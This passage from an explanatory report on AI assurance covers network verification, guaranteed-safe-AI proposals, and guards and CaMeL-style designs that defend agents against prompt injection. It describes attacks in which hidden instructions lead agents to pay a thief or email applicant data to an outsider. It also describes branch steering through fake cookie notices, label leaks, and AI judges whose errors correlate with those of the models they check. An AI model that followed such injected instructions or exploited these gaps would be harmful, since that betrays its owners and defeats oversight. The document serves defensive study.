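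The best verifiers combine both remedies and run on graphics processors. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a yearly contest between verifiers. Eleven teams took part, up from eight in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 winner settled 94% of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, which researchers had built in two months with an AI coding tool, settled nearly as many.

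### Why large networks are hard to verify

If a verifier keeps splitting the range, it will eventually get an exact answer for a network of this kind, because within a small enough part of the range every neuron is either always at zero or never at zero, and the whole network is a linear formula. But 50 undecided neurons can have 2⁵⁰ combinations of these two states, about a thousand trillion.

Researchers don't expect any verifier to be fast on every network, and one of the contest's benchmarks shows why. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built it from 3-SAT logic puzzles. Solving one means deciding whether some choice of true and false for each letter satisfies a list of conditions such as "A, or not B, or C". He turned each puzzle into a network with one input per letter. Half of the network checks the conditions, and the other half detects any input that isn't exactly 0 or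 1. Some input produces a particular output if and only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe no algorithm can do. Verifiers still succeed on many networks because most are easier than the worst case.

Manino knew the solutions beforehand, so his puzzles also reveal mistakes by the verifiers. Across the main track, Ladner and colleagues found that the fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one. The verifier is therefore part of the trusted base. The organisers want tools to eventually output proofs that a separate checker can confirm. Rounding is another weak point, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the computer running the network rounds its numbers, so their results can differ near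 a boundary.

### Training a network so that the bounds are tight

A developer who plans for verification can choose a network that is easier to verify. For x between −1 and 1, the network y = 1.5 − max(0, −x) gives the same answers as the two-neuron network. Interval arithmetic, the simplest method of proof, works on this network but not on the two-neuron one. It puts max(0, −x) between 0 and 1, so y is between 0.5 and 1.5, which is its true range.

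Nobody can rewrite a large network by hand like this, but developers can get the same effect through training. In ordinary training, a program adjusts the weights to improve the network's answer on each training picture. In certified training, the program also computes bounds on the output over all small changes to the picture, and adjusts the weights to make even the worst output within those bounds give the right answer.

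Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers this way. He then ran the leading verifier on 10,000 test pictures for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that a network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no permitted change alters the answer. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and a permitted change may alter all of them at once, each by up to the amount shown:

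| Test pictures | Permitted change | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Verifier ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 2 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet (200 categories) | 1 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
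| TinyImageNet | 1 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

The networks trained to withstand a barely visible change of 8 steps out of 255 misclassify more than four in ten unaltered pictures. In the first two rows, the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but the verifier also ran out of time on it more often. If all the unresolved pictures turned out to be robust, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%, so it is unknown which is more robust. The 2,994 unresolved checks alone used about 35 days of computing.

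The largest network in the 2026 contest was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters that first appeared in the 2022 set. The contest included 18 problems about it, ranging from changes to a single pixel to changes in all 150,528 input values. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are harder to verify. The contest included two image-classifying transformers that their designers had kept shallow and narrow. Each had fewer than 80,000 parameters and classified only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. The Llama model that Sheshadri and colleagues used for their auditing benchmark has 70 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as VGG16.

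### Randomized smoothing

These verifiers have to follow the calculation inside the network, so they take longer on larger networks. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter avoided this in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), which treats the network as a black box. To classify a picture, their method adds random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to every colour value and runs the network on the result. It repeats this many times and returns the most common answer.

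Suppose the network answers "stop sign" on a noisy copy with probability p, and an attacker alters the picture by a distance d, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The attack moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. If d is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the network must give mostly the same answers. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve is below z, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. Cohen and colleagues proved that in the worst case the probability of "stop sign" falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). This stays above one half, so that "stop sign" remains the most common answer, as long as d is less than

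R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

When colour values run from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9 give an R of about 0.64, since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. An attacker could use up this distance by changing one colour value by 0.64. If the attacker spread the change evenly over the 150,528 values of a full-size photograph, each could change by only 0.0016, less than half a step on the usual 0-to-255 scale.

Nobody knows p exactly, so the method estimates it by sampling. If 100,000 noisy copies all give the same answer, the formula for clean test runs gives 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99993, which makes R about 3.8σ. These statistics hold even though the attacker chooses the picture, because the computer draws the noise independently each time. They failed for the mail assistant because the fraudster chose the messages. Goldwasser and colleagues' defence against backdoors relies on random inputs in much the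 same way.

The method works on a network of any size, as long as the owner has the computing power to run it thousands of times for each picture. The guarantee applies to the noisy procedure, not to the network inside it. More noise gives a larger radius but hides more of the picture. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of test pictures at a radius of 0.5.

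### From pixels to the world

A certificate of robustness guarantees only that small changes to the input values won't change the answer, which may still be wrong. A picture of a pedestrian in fog, or of one carrying a ladder, differs from every training picture by far more than 8 steps per colour value, and these are the cases a car maker worries about.

Researchers have tried to specify changes in meaning instead. One contest benchmark uses sentences such as those in which a user asks whether she is talking to a robot. Its designers reworded each sentence in many ways, used a language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contains all the lists. The verifier has to prove that a small classifier gives the same answer for every point in the box. A company could build a prompt injection filter this way. But an attacker might find a wording that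 falls outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the language model that turns words into numbers.

In another benchmark, a network steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. Its designers wanted to make claims about the aircraft's position rather than about pixels, so they put a second network in front of the controller. This second network generates an image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that describe the surroundings. The combined network has only these four inputs, so a verifier can cover a range of positions. The proof depends on whether the generated images resemble real camera images.

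### Guaranteed safe AI

The image generator is a small example of a world model, a mathematical description of how a system's outputs affect its surroundings. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building such models for AI systems in general. A safety specification would define mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier would then check the AI system, or each output it proposes, against the specification and the world model, and issue a certificate that others can audit. The certificate could be a proof that the system always meets the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

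The argument against relying on tests is familiar from the Air Force's tiger teams. ChatGPT's developers tested it for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

World models in the proposal vary in strength. A weak one is an uninterpretable simulator learned from data. A better one is a model of causes and effects that human experts have fully checked, and better still is a model proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of a panel of judges, through hand-written rules for a few limited properties, to a complete account of what people might want in every situation. The AI system can remain a black box because the argument depends on the other components.

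### A certificate for the mail assistant

The designer of the mail assistant might start by specifying that no money goes to an account off the approved list and that no more than $10,000 leaves in a day. Her world model describes the bank, which carries out each order from the guard exactly once, and the list, which only the owner can change. It sets no limits on what the mail contains or how the language model responds, so the certificate has to hold for any mail and any response. The guard makes this possible, and the certificate is little more than the proof for the payment routine and a written description of the bank.

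She might then want to guarantee that the assistant pays only for goods that have arrived. Her world model now has to include deliveries, suppliers' clerks, and fraudsters who take over a supplier's mailbox. If the model allows for false messages from suppliers, no rule based only on the mail can pass verification, because the same message could arrive whether or not the goods had. So she has to redesign the assistant to require a warehouse receipt as well.

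Warehouse staff make mistakes too, so the guarantee is probabilistic. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system with a proof will meet its specification for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If one receipt in 1,000 is false and the company makes 250 payments a year, the chance of a year without a wrong payment is at least 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 78%. With one false receipt in 10,000, that minimum is about 97.5%.

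The owner may really want the assistant to handle the mail in the company's best interests. Nobody knows how to write that specification.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to put the proposal into practice through a programme first directed by David Dalrymple. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has £59 million. It runs from mid-2024 to late 2027. The original plan had three parts: tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs; a team to develop AI that could use them; and trials in areas such as balancing the electricity grid. ARIA hoped to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that checks such guarantees.

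In November 2025 ARIA stopped choosing a team for the AI part, which was due to start in early 2026. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that recent frontier models had kept exceeding his expectations, so many of the abilities he had meant to fund would probably be developed without that funding. ARIA moved the £18 million for this part to the tools. It later dropped a planned second round of trials on physical systems. The trials were meant to demonstrate a much less risky way of deploying AI than a general chat service. ARIA had assumed that companies might hold back high-risk models, and says that the pace of progress disproved this.

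Nora Ammann then took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on tools that let large numbers of AI agents produce verified software and models, with cybersecurity as the first application. In a funding call that closed in July 2026, it sought teams to build verified components and others to attack them. Dalrymple's favoured demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly communicate over the open internet.

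A firewall is ordinary software with a specification about messages, so the programme has moved towards the kind of problem on which seL4 and the HACMS vehicles had already succeeded. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the prospects for agreement, so it doesn't show that the wider plan was technically impossible. But the plan remains largely untested, and ARIA is still building the tools. One early project interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. Neither Ammann's plan nor ARIA's page reports a frontier AI system running a physical process under a guarantee.

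Ammann still wants to reach physical systems as the tools mature, and one technique she favours is the neural certificate. For example, suppose a neural network controls a heater. Let x be the room's temperature minus the target, and suppose that in the world model the network's correction u changes this difference to x + u. By bounding the network's output, a verifier proves that for every x in a range centred on zero, u has the opposite sign to x and is between 0.5 and 1.5 times its size. The size of x then at least halves at every step, so the room approaches the target from any starting temperature in the range. The size of x therefore serves as a certificate that the system settles.

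Nobody could find such a quantity by hand for a power grid, but an AI system could train a second network to compute one. The checker then needs only to confirm that the quantity falls at every step, but this is also network verification and has the same size limits. The certificate problems in the 2026 contest involve at most six changing quantities and networks of about 4,000 parameters or fewer.

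### Objections and replies

World models are weakest where a system's effects depend on people or other living things. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't show whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells. They also doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to interpret. Instead, they suggest listing everything a person might do and requiring the specification to hold in every case. This works for the guard, which can hold back a payment whatever the mail contains, but works badly for a chat model that gives medical advice. If the world model allows for the possibility that readers misunderstand any sentence, the verifier will reject every answer.

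They also reply that an AI system could be dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if such planning is possible, good enough world models must be possible too. But the model that guides a capable system's plans could be a set of weights that no human can check, and the certificate requires a model that people have reason to trust. Another reply is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model merely makes them explicit. That is true, and explicit assumptions are easier to challenge. Still, a tester can learn from the world without being able to describe it, just as someone can try a drug on patients without a model of the cell.

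Specifications of harm are missing as well. Proving that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a definition of harm and a world model detailed enough to predict the advice's effects. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring only that the system never give advice it believes to be harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to read beliefs from a network. Their more convincing answer is to work in narrow domains, though general-purpose assistants aren't confined to one. A car can have rules about collisions and traffic law, and a program that designs medicines can have a limit on how dangerous its molecules may be. Engineers already write specifications like these for aircraft and medical devices.

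Ammann's programme also funds research on helping people find gaps in specifications, and on how those affected should decide which risks are acceptable.

The remaining objection is that a proof covers the model and not the world. The formula (1 − ε)ⁿ resolves this only if somebody can justify ε. The company could estimate the share of false warehouse receipts by checking a sample, but the estimate would no longer hold once a thief learned which clerk signs without looking. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, which makes any ε measured beforehand doubtful. Ammann proposes monitoring the system while it runs to check whether events still fit the model, and some designs would switch to a simpler backup controller if they don't. This suits a heater, which drifts slowly, better than a bank transfer, which may be irreversible by the time anyone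 notices a problem.

Casper and Mindermann concluded in July 2026 that these methods cannot yet give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier models. They see promise in a looser version that uses an AI system which takes no actions itself. This system estimates the probability that another system's proposed action would violate any plausible reading of the specification, and blocks the action if the risk is too high. Some designs could in principle put a numerical limit on the estimator's errors. Such an estimator could judge whether an invoice from an approved supplier looks forged, which the guard can't do, but it would add another learned component to the trusted base.

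## Experiments on AI systems designed to limit or expose what a model can do

The guard in the mail assistant supports a claim about payments even though nobody can verify the language model that reads the mail. Researchers have built and tested more flexible systems of this kind, which leave the model unchanged and restrict the effects it can have. Other researchers change the model itself, by withholding dangerous knowledge during training or by training a network whose workings people can read.

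### Safe use of AI

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby, who specialize in safety-critical software, distinguish "safe AI" from "safe use of AI". Safe AI means trying to make the model itself trustworthy, while safe use means treating the model as an untrusted black box and adding a guard that checks its behavior while the system runs. Bloomfield and Rushby think that AI developers have drifted towards safe AI as models take over more of each system, and that they should favor safe use instead.

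Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers can give assurance for traditional software because they know exactly how it works, whereas nobody knows exactly how a neural network works. Further training and careful prompting suppress many of a language model's faults but leave a huge number of individually rare ones, which testers are unlikely to find. A guard, by contrast, can be ordinary software, small enough to verify. Bloomfield and Rushby also want several layers of protection, so that no single failure causes an accident.

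The approach works best when the system has a specific purpose, because engineers can then list the harms it might do, work out how dependable it has to be, and design the guard to match. Bloomfield and Rushby call the alternative, aligning opaque models, "an intractable problem", but they don't demonstrate this in their two-page position paper, which contains no experiments. Evidence that a guarded model can still do useful work has to come from systems that people have built.

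### Separating the plan from the mail

The simple guard only handles paying invoices, but an owner may want something different from the assistant every day. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, introduced CaMeL, a system meant for assistants whose tasks vary like this.

Suppose the owner types, "Pay the invoices that came today and email each supplier a confirmation." A privileged language model turns this request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. The program fetches today's messages, extracts the payee, account and amount from each, pays the invoices, and sends the confirmations. The privileged model never has access to the messages, so nothing in them can add a step to the program.

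An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. Whenever the plan requires understanding a text, the interpreter passes the text to a second, quarantined model. That model has no tools and can only fill in the values the program requires, as the mail-reading component did in the simpler design.

Hidden instructions can still make the quarantined model fill in a thief's account number. The plan would then run as written and pay the thief. Simon Willison, the programmer who proposed the two-model arrangement in 2023, acknowledges in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that his version had this gap. CaMeL's interpreter closes it by attaching to every value a record of where the value came from and who may read it. Anything computed from that value inherits the record. An account number taken from a message therefore counts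 as untrusted, however plausible it looks.

Before each action, the interpreter runs a policy, a short piece of ordinary code that inspects the values and their labels. A payment policy might allow payments to accounts on the owner's list and require the owner's approval for any others. An email policy might block any message containing something the recipient isn't allowed to read, such as a confirmation to a supplier that includes the company's bank balance.

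The trusted base consists of the interpreter, the policies, the labels on tool outputs, and the owner's own request. The policies still apply if the privileged model writes a foolish plan. The argument doesn't depend on either model recognising an attack.

### What CaMeL costs and what it stops

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, messaging, banking and travel tasks, with 35 goals that an attacker might pursue by prompt injection. In their revised results, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an agent without defences. It also used nearly three times as many tokens. *ToolFence* (2026), which introduces another defence for tool-using agents, likewise found CaMeL significantly slower than lightweight defences based on prompts or filters.

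An independent rerun was less favourable. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with its policies switched on and off. They also ran an agent of their own called Randori. These are their results with one of the models, MiMo-v2.5:

| Agent | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
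| CaMeL, policies on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori, never allowed to trust outside data | 26 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

Switching the policies on cut CaMeL's completed tasks by nearly half, and with GPT-5.2 the number also fell to 18. Sixteen tasks are too few for a precise estimate, and banking may be unusually hard because so many of its tasks end in a payment. But a similar system by another team had about as large a drop on AgentDojo's messaging tasks, from 15 of 21 to 8. That team observed that many tasks involve data flows that no secure policy would allow. In real use, the assistant could ask the owner about a blocked action, so some of the tasks that failed would interrupt the owner instead. Willison worries that people who have to approve one action after another will end up approving everything.

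Garby and colleagues also sorted the 144 combinations of task and attack by what would stop the attack. In 97, the attack needs an action that no sensible plan for the task would contain, such as sending money when the owner asked for a summary of recent transactions. Fixing the plan in advance should be enough to stop these. The other 47 attacks can succeed within a legitimate plan, so the system depends on labels and policies to stop them. An overall success rate combines both groups, so an agent can score well on security even if its policies stop very few attacks.

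With the policies off, CaMeL's fixed plan failed twice where it should have been enough. The task was to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. The privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every available tool, so although the plan was fixed, the file's contents could still determine which tool ran.

Randori completes more tasks because its planner may declare, before seeing any outside data, that it will trust a particular value, such as the account number in a file the owner has named. Garby and colleagues, who call this endorsement, counted two successful attacks on Randori in 1,296 runs over three models, both with GPT-5.2. In both, the owner asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file that the attacker had replaced. Debenedetti and colleagues had reported the same kind of failure and said that CaMeL isn't meant to prevent it. Labels can't be used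 to distinguish an honest payment instruction from a false one when both arrive in the file that the owner said to follow. Similarly, CaMeL would let an approved supplier bill for goods that never arrived, and it doesn't stop a message from causing the quarantined model to write a false summary for the owner.

### Leaks in the labels

CaMeL's designers argued for its security but did not prove the interpreter correct, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in how it tracks data. One gap is a kind of leak that computer scientists have known about since the 1970s. The interpreter updates a variable's label only when the program assigns to it, so a program can reveal that a bank balance is high by leaving a variable unchanged. The variable keeps its public label, and the program can send an email that depends on it.

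The loop that reruns a plan after a failure can also leak information. Whether a policy blocks an attempt may depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact, and many attempts can reveal the whole secret. The covert channels in the Air Force's security kernels worked similarly, through requests that the system accepted or refused. An attacker can't write CaMeL's plans, which makes these leaks harder to exploit, but they show that the original guarantee was weaker than a reader might suppose.

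Garby and colleagues responded by designing a small programming language for agents. They proved that changing the secret inputs of any program in the language doesn't change the probabilities of its publicly visible outputs, except that it may affect whether the program finishes. The theorem is about probabilities because a language model's answers vary. It also covers programs that a model writes while the agent is running, and its guarantee for secrets holds even if an attacker chooses all the untrusted data. The Lean proof assistant checked the proofs, which describe the same interpreter that calls the model.

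This puts part of an AI agent in the same class of software as seL4. A person can examine the remaining assumptions, which are that the tools label their data correctly and check labels before acting. A planner that endorses data too freely can still undo the protection against false instructions, but not the protection of secrets.

Another limitation of CaMeL is that its policies check one action at a time, while the program is running. An owner might want a rule about the whole run, such as that the assistant must pay each invoice or hold it for her. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check between writing the plan and running it. The system turns the plan into a diagram of states and steps, and a tool called a model checker examines every path through the diagram. If a path breaks a rule, the tool returns that path and the privileged model tries to repair the plan.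 Restricting the planner to a simple subset of Python makes this possible. The checker can still reject a safe plan, mainly because it treats every loop as if it could run any number of times.

### Several agents together

Companies increasingly divide work among AI agents, with a coordinator assigning tasks to the others. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked whether such a team is secure if every agent runs CaMeL. They told a coordinator to send a colleague a summary of the job applicants in a database, where they had hidden an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinator and the agent that read the database both kept to their plans, but the coordinator pasted the summary, including the hidden instruction, into its request to a third agent that sends messages. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner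 added a step to email the data to the outsider.

A team of AI agents can be insecure even when each agent is secure by its own standard. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that this is close to unavoidable: under mild assumptions about what the agents can do, any team with a tool that returns untrusted data will, for some request, let that data change a plan. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents one channel for instructions and another for data that the receiving planner can't see. The interpreter rejects any instruction whose text depends on what a tool returned.

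They tried 949 attacks on each of five models, using a version of AgentDojo that divides the work among agents:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column are weak evidence by themselves. The bottom row shows that GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so the benchmark's attacks are too easy to separate the designs on that model. Defences added to finished models have tended to do well against fixed attacks like these and then fail against attackers who adapt to them. Peters-Gill and colleagues make the same point about GPT-5.5's score, noting that adaptive red teams have broken through every frontier model in a large trial. The better reason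 to trust multi-CaMeL is the argument about which text a planner can see, but that argument has a gap, because their interpreter inherits CaMeL's trouble with variables that a program leaves unchanged.

CaMeL seems to reduce performance less as models improve. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average and by less than one point for the strongest two. Most of the failures came from committing to a plan too early. A CaMeL agent can only follow a path that its planner foresaw, so it can't add a step when it finds something unexpected, as an ordinary agent can.

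### Agents that use a screen

Foreseeing every path is much harder when an agent uses a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the privileged model writes plans that cover what might appear, such as a cookie notice or a login page. A quarantined model looks at the screen and answers the questions in the plan. These plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 in AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the design kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models, and some small open models did better with it than without it.

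The attacker can still choose which branch of the plan the agent follows. Almost any plan for a web task includes closing cookie notices, so an advertiser can draw a fake one that leads to a malicious site. The agent then does something its plan allows, but in a place its owner would never have chosen. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Policies don't easily stop it because "click at this point", unlike "send money", has no fixed meaning.

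Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, built a benchmark of 101 such tasks. The attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against ordinary agents and 89.5% against agents with only the two-model split. The team then changed the plan so that it lists in advance where each branch may lead and what values it may use, much as the mail guard has its list of accounts. No attack succeeded against this version, and it kept 97% of its usefulness when not under attack. The same team designed both the defence and the test, so attackers who study the defence may do better.

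Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's designers, also co-wrote the work on agent teams and both studies on screens. This overlap makes the reruns by Garby and colleagues, which produced less favorable results, especially useful.

### When the guard is itself an AI model

An ordinary program can compare an account number with a list, but it can't easily tell whether an invoice from an approved supplier looks forged. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a guard can hardly check a car's perception without some perception of its own. In such cases the guard may have to be another AI model. Bloomfield and Rushby ask that this model be diverse, meaning built differently enough from the main model to make different mistakes.

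Suppose the model that reads the mail misses 1 forged invoice in 100, and a second model that checks its work also misses 1 in 100. If they fail independently, both miss the same forgery once in 10,000.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, shows how far off such a calculation can be. Students at two universities worked separately from the same specification to write 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The versions failed on average on only about 7 inputs in 10,000. Given their individual failure rates, if failures were independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 126 of a million inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two inputs eight versions failed at once.

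Language models have more in common than those students did, since companies train them on much of the same text. Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions with four possible answers, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. A buyer who picks the best models from two rival firms may therefore get less diversity than expected.

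Goel, Strüber and colleagues found a related pattern in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). A model acting as a judge gives higher marks to models whose mistakes resemble its own. They also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Both studies relied mainly on test questions and on models that newer ones have since replaced, so the figures may not carry over to forged invoices. The findings are still discouraging for anyone who hopes to check a strong model with another strong model.

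The combined system's reliability depends on how often the guard misses forgeries that have already fooled the main model. If it misses 40% of those, the pair lets through 1 forgery in 250, even though the guard catches 99% of forgeries overall. Measuring this takes a lot of testing, because the company would need about 30,000 forged invoices to collect 300 that fool the main model. A fraudster can also search for forgeries that fool both models. Willison objects to AI guards for this reason, and he considers 99% a failing grade in security.

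A designer can instead get some diversity by giving the guard different input from the main model. A guard that receives only the completed form can't follow an instruction hidden in the message, however similar its training is to the main model's. But it would also have less information for judging whether the invoice is genuine.

### When nobody can define a bad action

All these guards need a test for whether an action is acceptable, and for open-ended agents there often isn't one. Bloomfield and Rushby concede this about general-purpose agents that write software, do research or answer letters, whose correct behaviour is hard to specify and hard to check even afterwards. A guard can check whether a payment exceeds $10,000, but not whether a research summary leaves out the one study that matters or whether deleting an old folder was a mistake.

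Some designers openly accept a loss of generality. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses designs by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere, who write that their designs "explicitly prevent" agents "from solving arbitrary tasks". This trade-off is least attractive to customers who want an agent to handle whatever comes up. Even in engineering, where limits on physical systems are often well defined, designers have made only limited use of formal verification and of monitoring while the agent runs. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, found this in all four fields they surveyed: power systems, vehicles and robots, supercomputing, and communication networks.

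The objection is right about the quality of the agent's work but weaker about the damage it can do. An owner who can't define good research can still limit how much money the agent spends, who may receive the company's data, and which machines the agent may reach. Those limits support a claim about the worst the agent can do through the channels they cover, but not a claim that it does its job well.

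They also don't help when the harm lies in what a model tells its user. A guard would have to recognise every dangerous explanation, such as how to make a biological weapon, however it was worded. If the developer publishes the model's weights, users can run the model without the guard.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer could instead try to keep a model from ever learning the dangerous material. To test this, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), each on about 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they first filtered the text, using a list of suspicious terms to flag documents that might bear on biological threats. In the more selective version of the filter, they then used a small trained classifier to choose which flagged documents to remove. Filtering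 added less than 1% to the computation used in training.

The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats, and the researchers found no loss on unrelated subjects. The researchers then trained the models further on the missing material, as an attacker with access to the weights could. Safeguards added to a finished model usually fail within a few dozen steps of such training. The filtered models substantially resisted it for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as long as the best added safeguards tested.

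The difference makes sense if the added safeguards mostly train a model not to reveal knowledge it still contains, because an attacker then only has to undo that training. With a filtered model, the attacker has to supply the missing knowledge. The amount of text required isn't prohibitive, since 300 million tokens is about 0.05% of the original training text, and someone with more data and patience might get further. But the attacker also has to find the right material and recognize it, which an amateur may not be able to do.

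The filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in their input, such as in a document fetched by a search tool, so a company offering such a model would also have to monitor what its tools return. The models were also small by current standards. A more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology, and the experiment can't show how likely that is.

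Filtering training data gives a designer a record of what the model was trained on, which can serve as evidence that inspecting the finished model would not provide. Someone has to specify which documents are too dangerous to include, and much of the relevant science has medical uses. Filtering is better suited to removing knowledge than habits, because a developer can remove the documents that explain a laboratory procedure, but flattery and deceit appear in a great deal of ordinary writing.

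### Models that people can read

If people could follow how a model reaches its answers, they could argue about its behaviour without treating it as a black box. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that developers often can and should build such models from the start. A common alternative is to train an opaque model and add a second, simpler one that explains its decisions. Rudin objects that the explanation can't be completely faithful, because then it could replace the original. An explanation that matches the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a person affected by a decision can't tell whether hers is one of them.

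Her best-known example is COMPAS, a program for predicting reoffending. An algorithm that searches for short lists of rules produced a list of three. The list predicts a new arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. On data from Florida, these rules did about as well as COMPAS, whose developer keeps its workings secret. Anyone can read the rules and dispute them, for example by asking whether age should count.

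Rudin doubts that accuracy and readability conflict much when the data consists of meaningful quantities such as age and number of offences. A forgery guard for the mail assistant could use data of this kind for part of its work. For example, a list of rules might hold any invoice with a new account number, an unusual amount or an unfamiliar sending address. The rules would probably also make different mistakes from the language model, because they would use different information.

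No such list of quantities exists for free text, so developers use neural networks for it, and making these networks readable takes a lot of computing power. *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes small language models that a team at OpenAI trained on computer code while forcing nearly all the weights to zero, about 999 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron connects to only a few others. To find the part of a model responsible for a particular task, the team removed everything the model didn't need for it.

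One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A sparse model does this with a circuit of only a few connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another detects whether it is single or double, and a later step copies that information to the end of the text. The circuit does the task with the rest of the model switched off, and the model fails without it. Across a set of simple tasks, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well.

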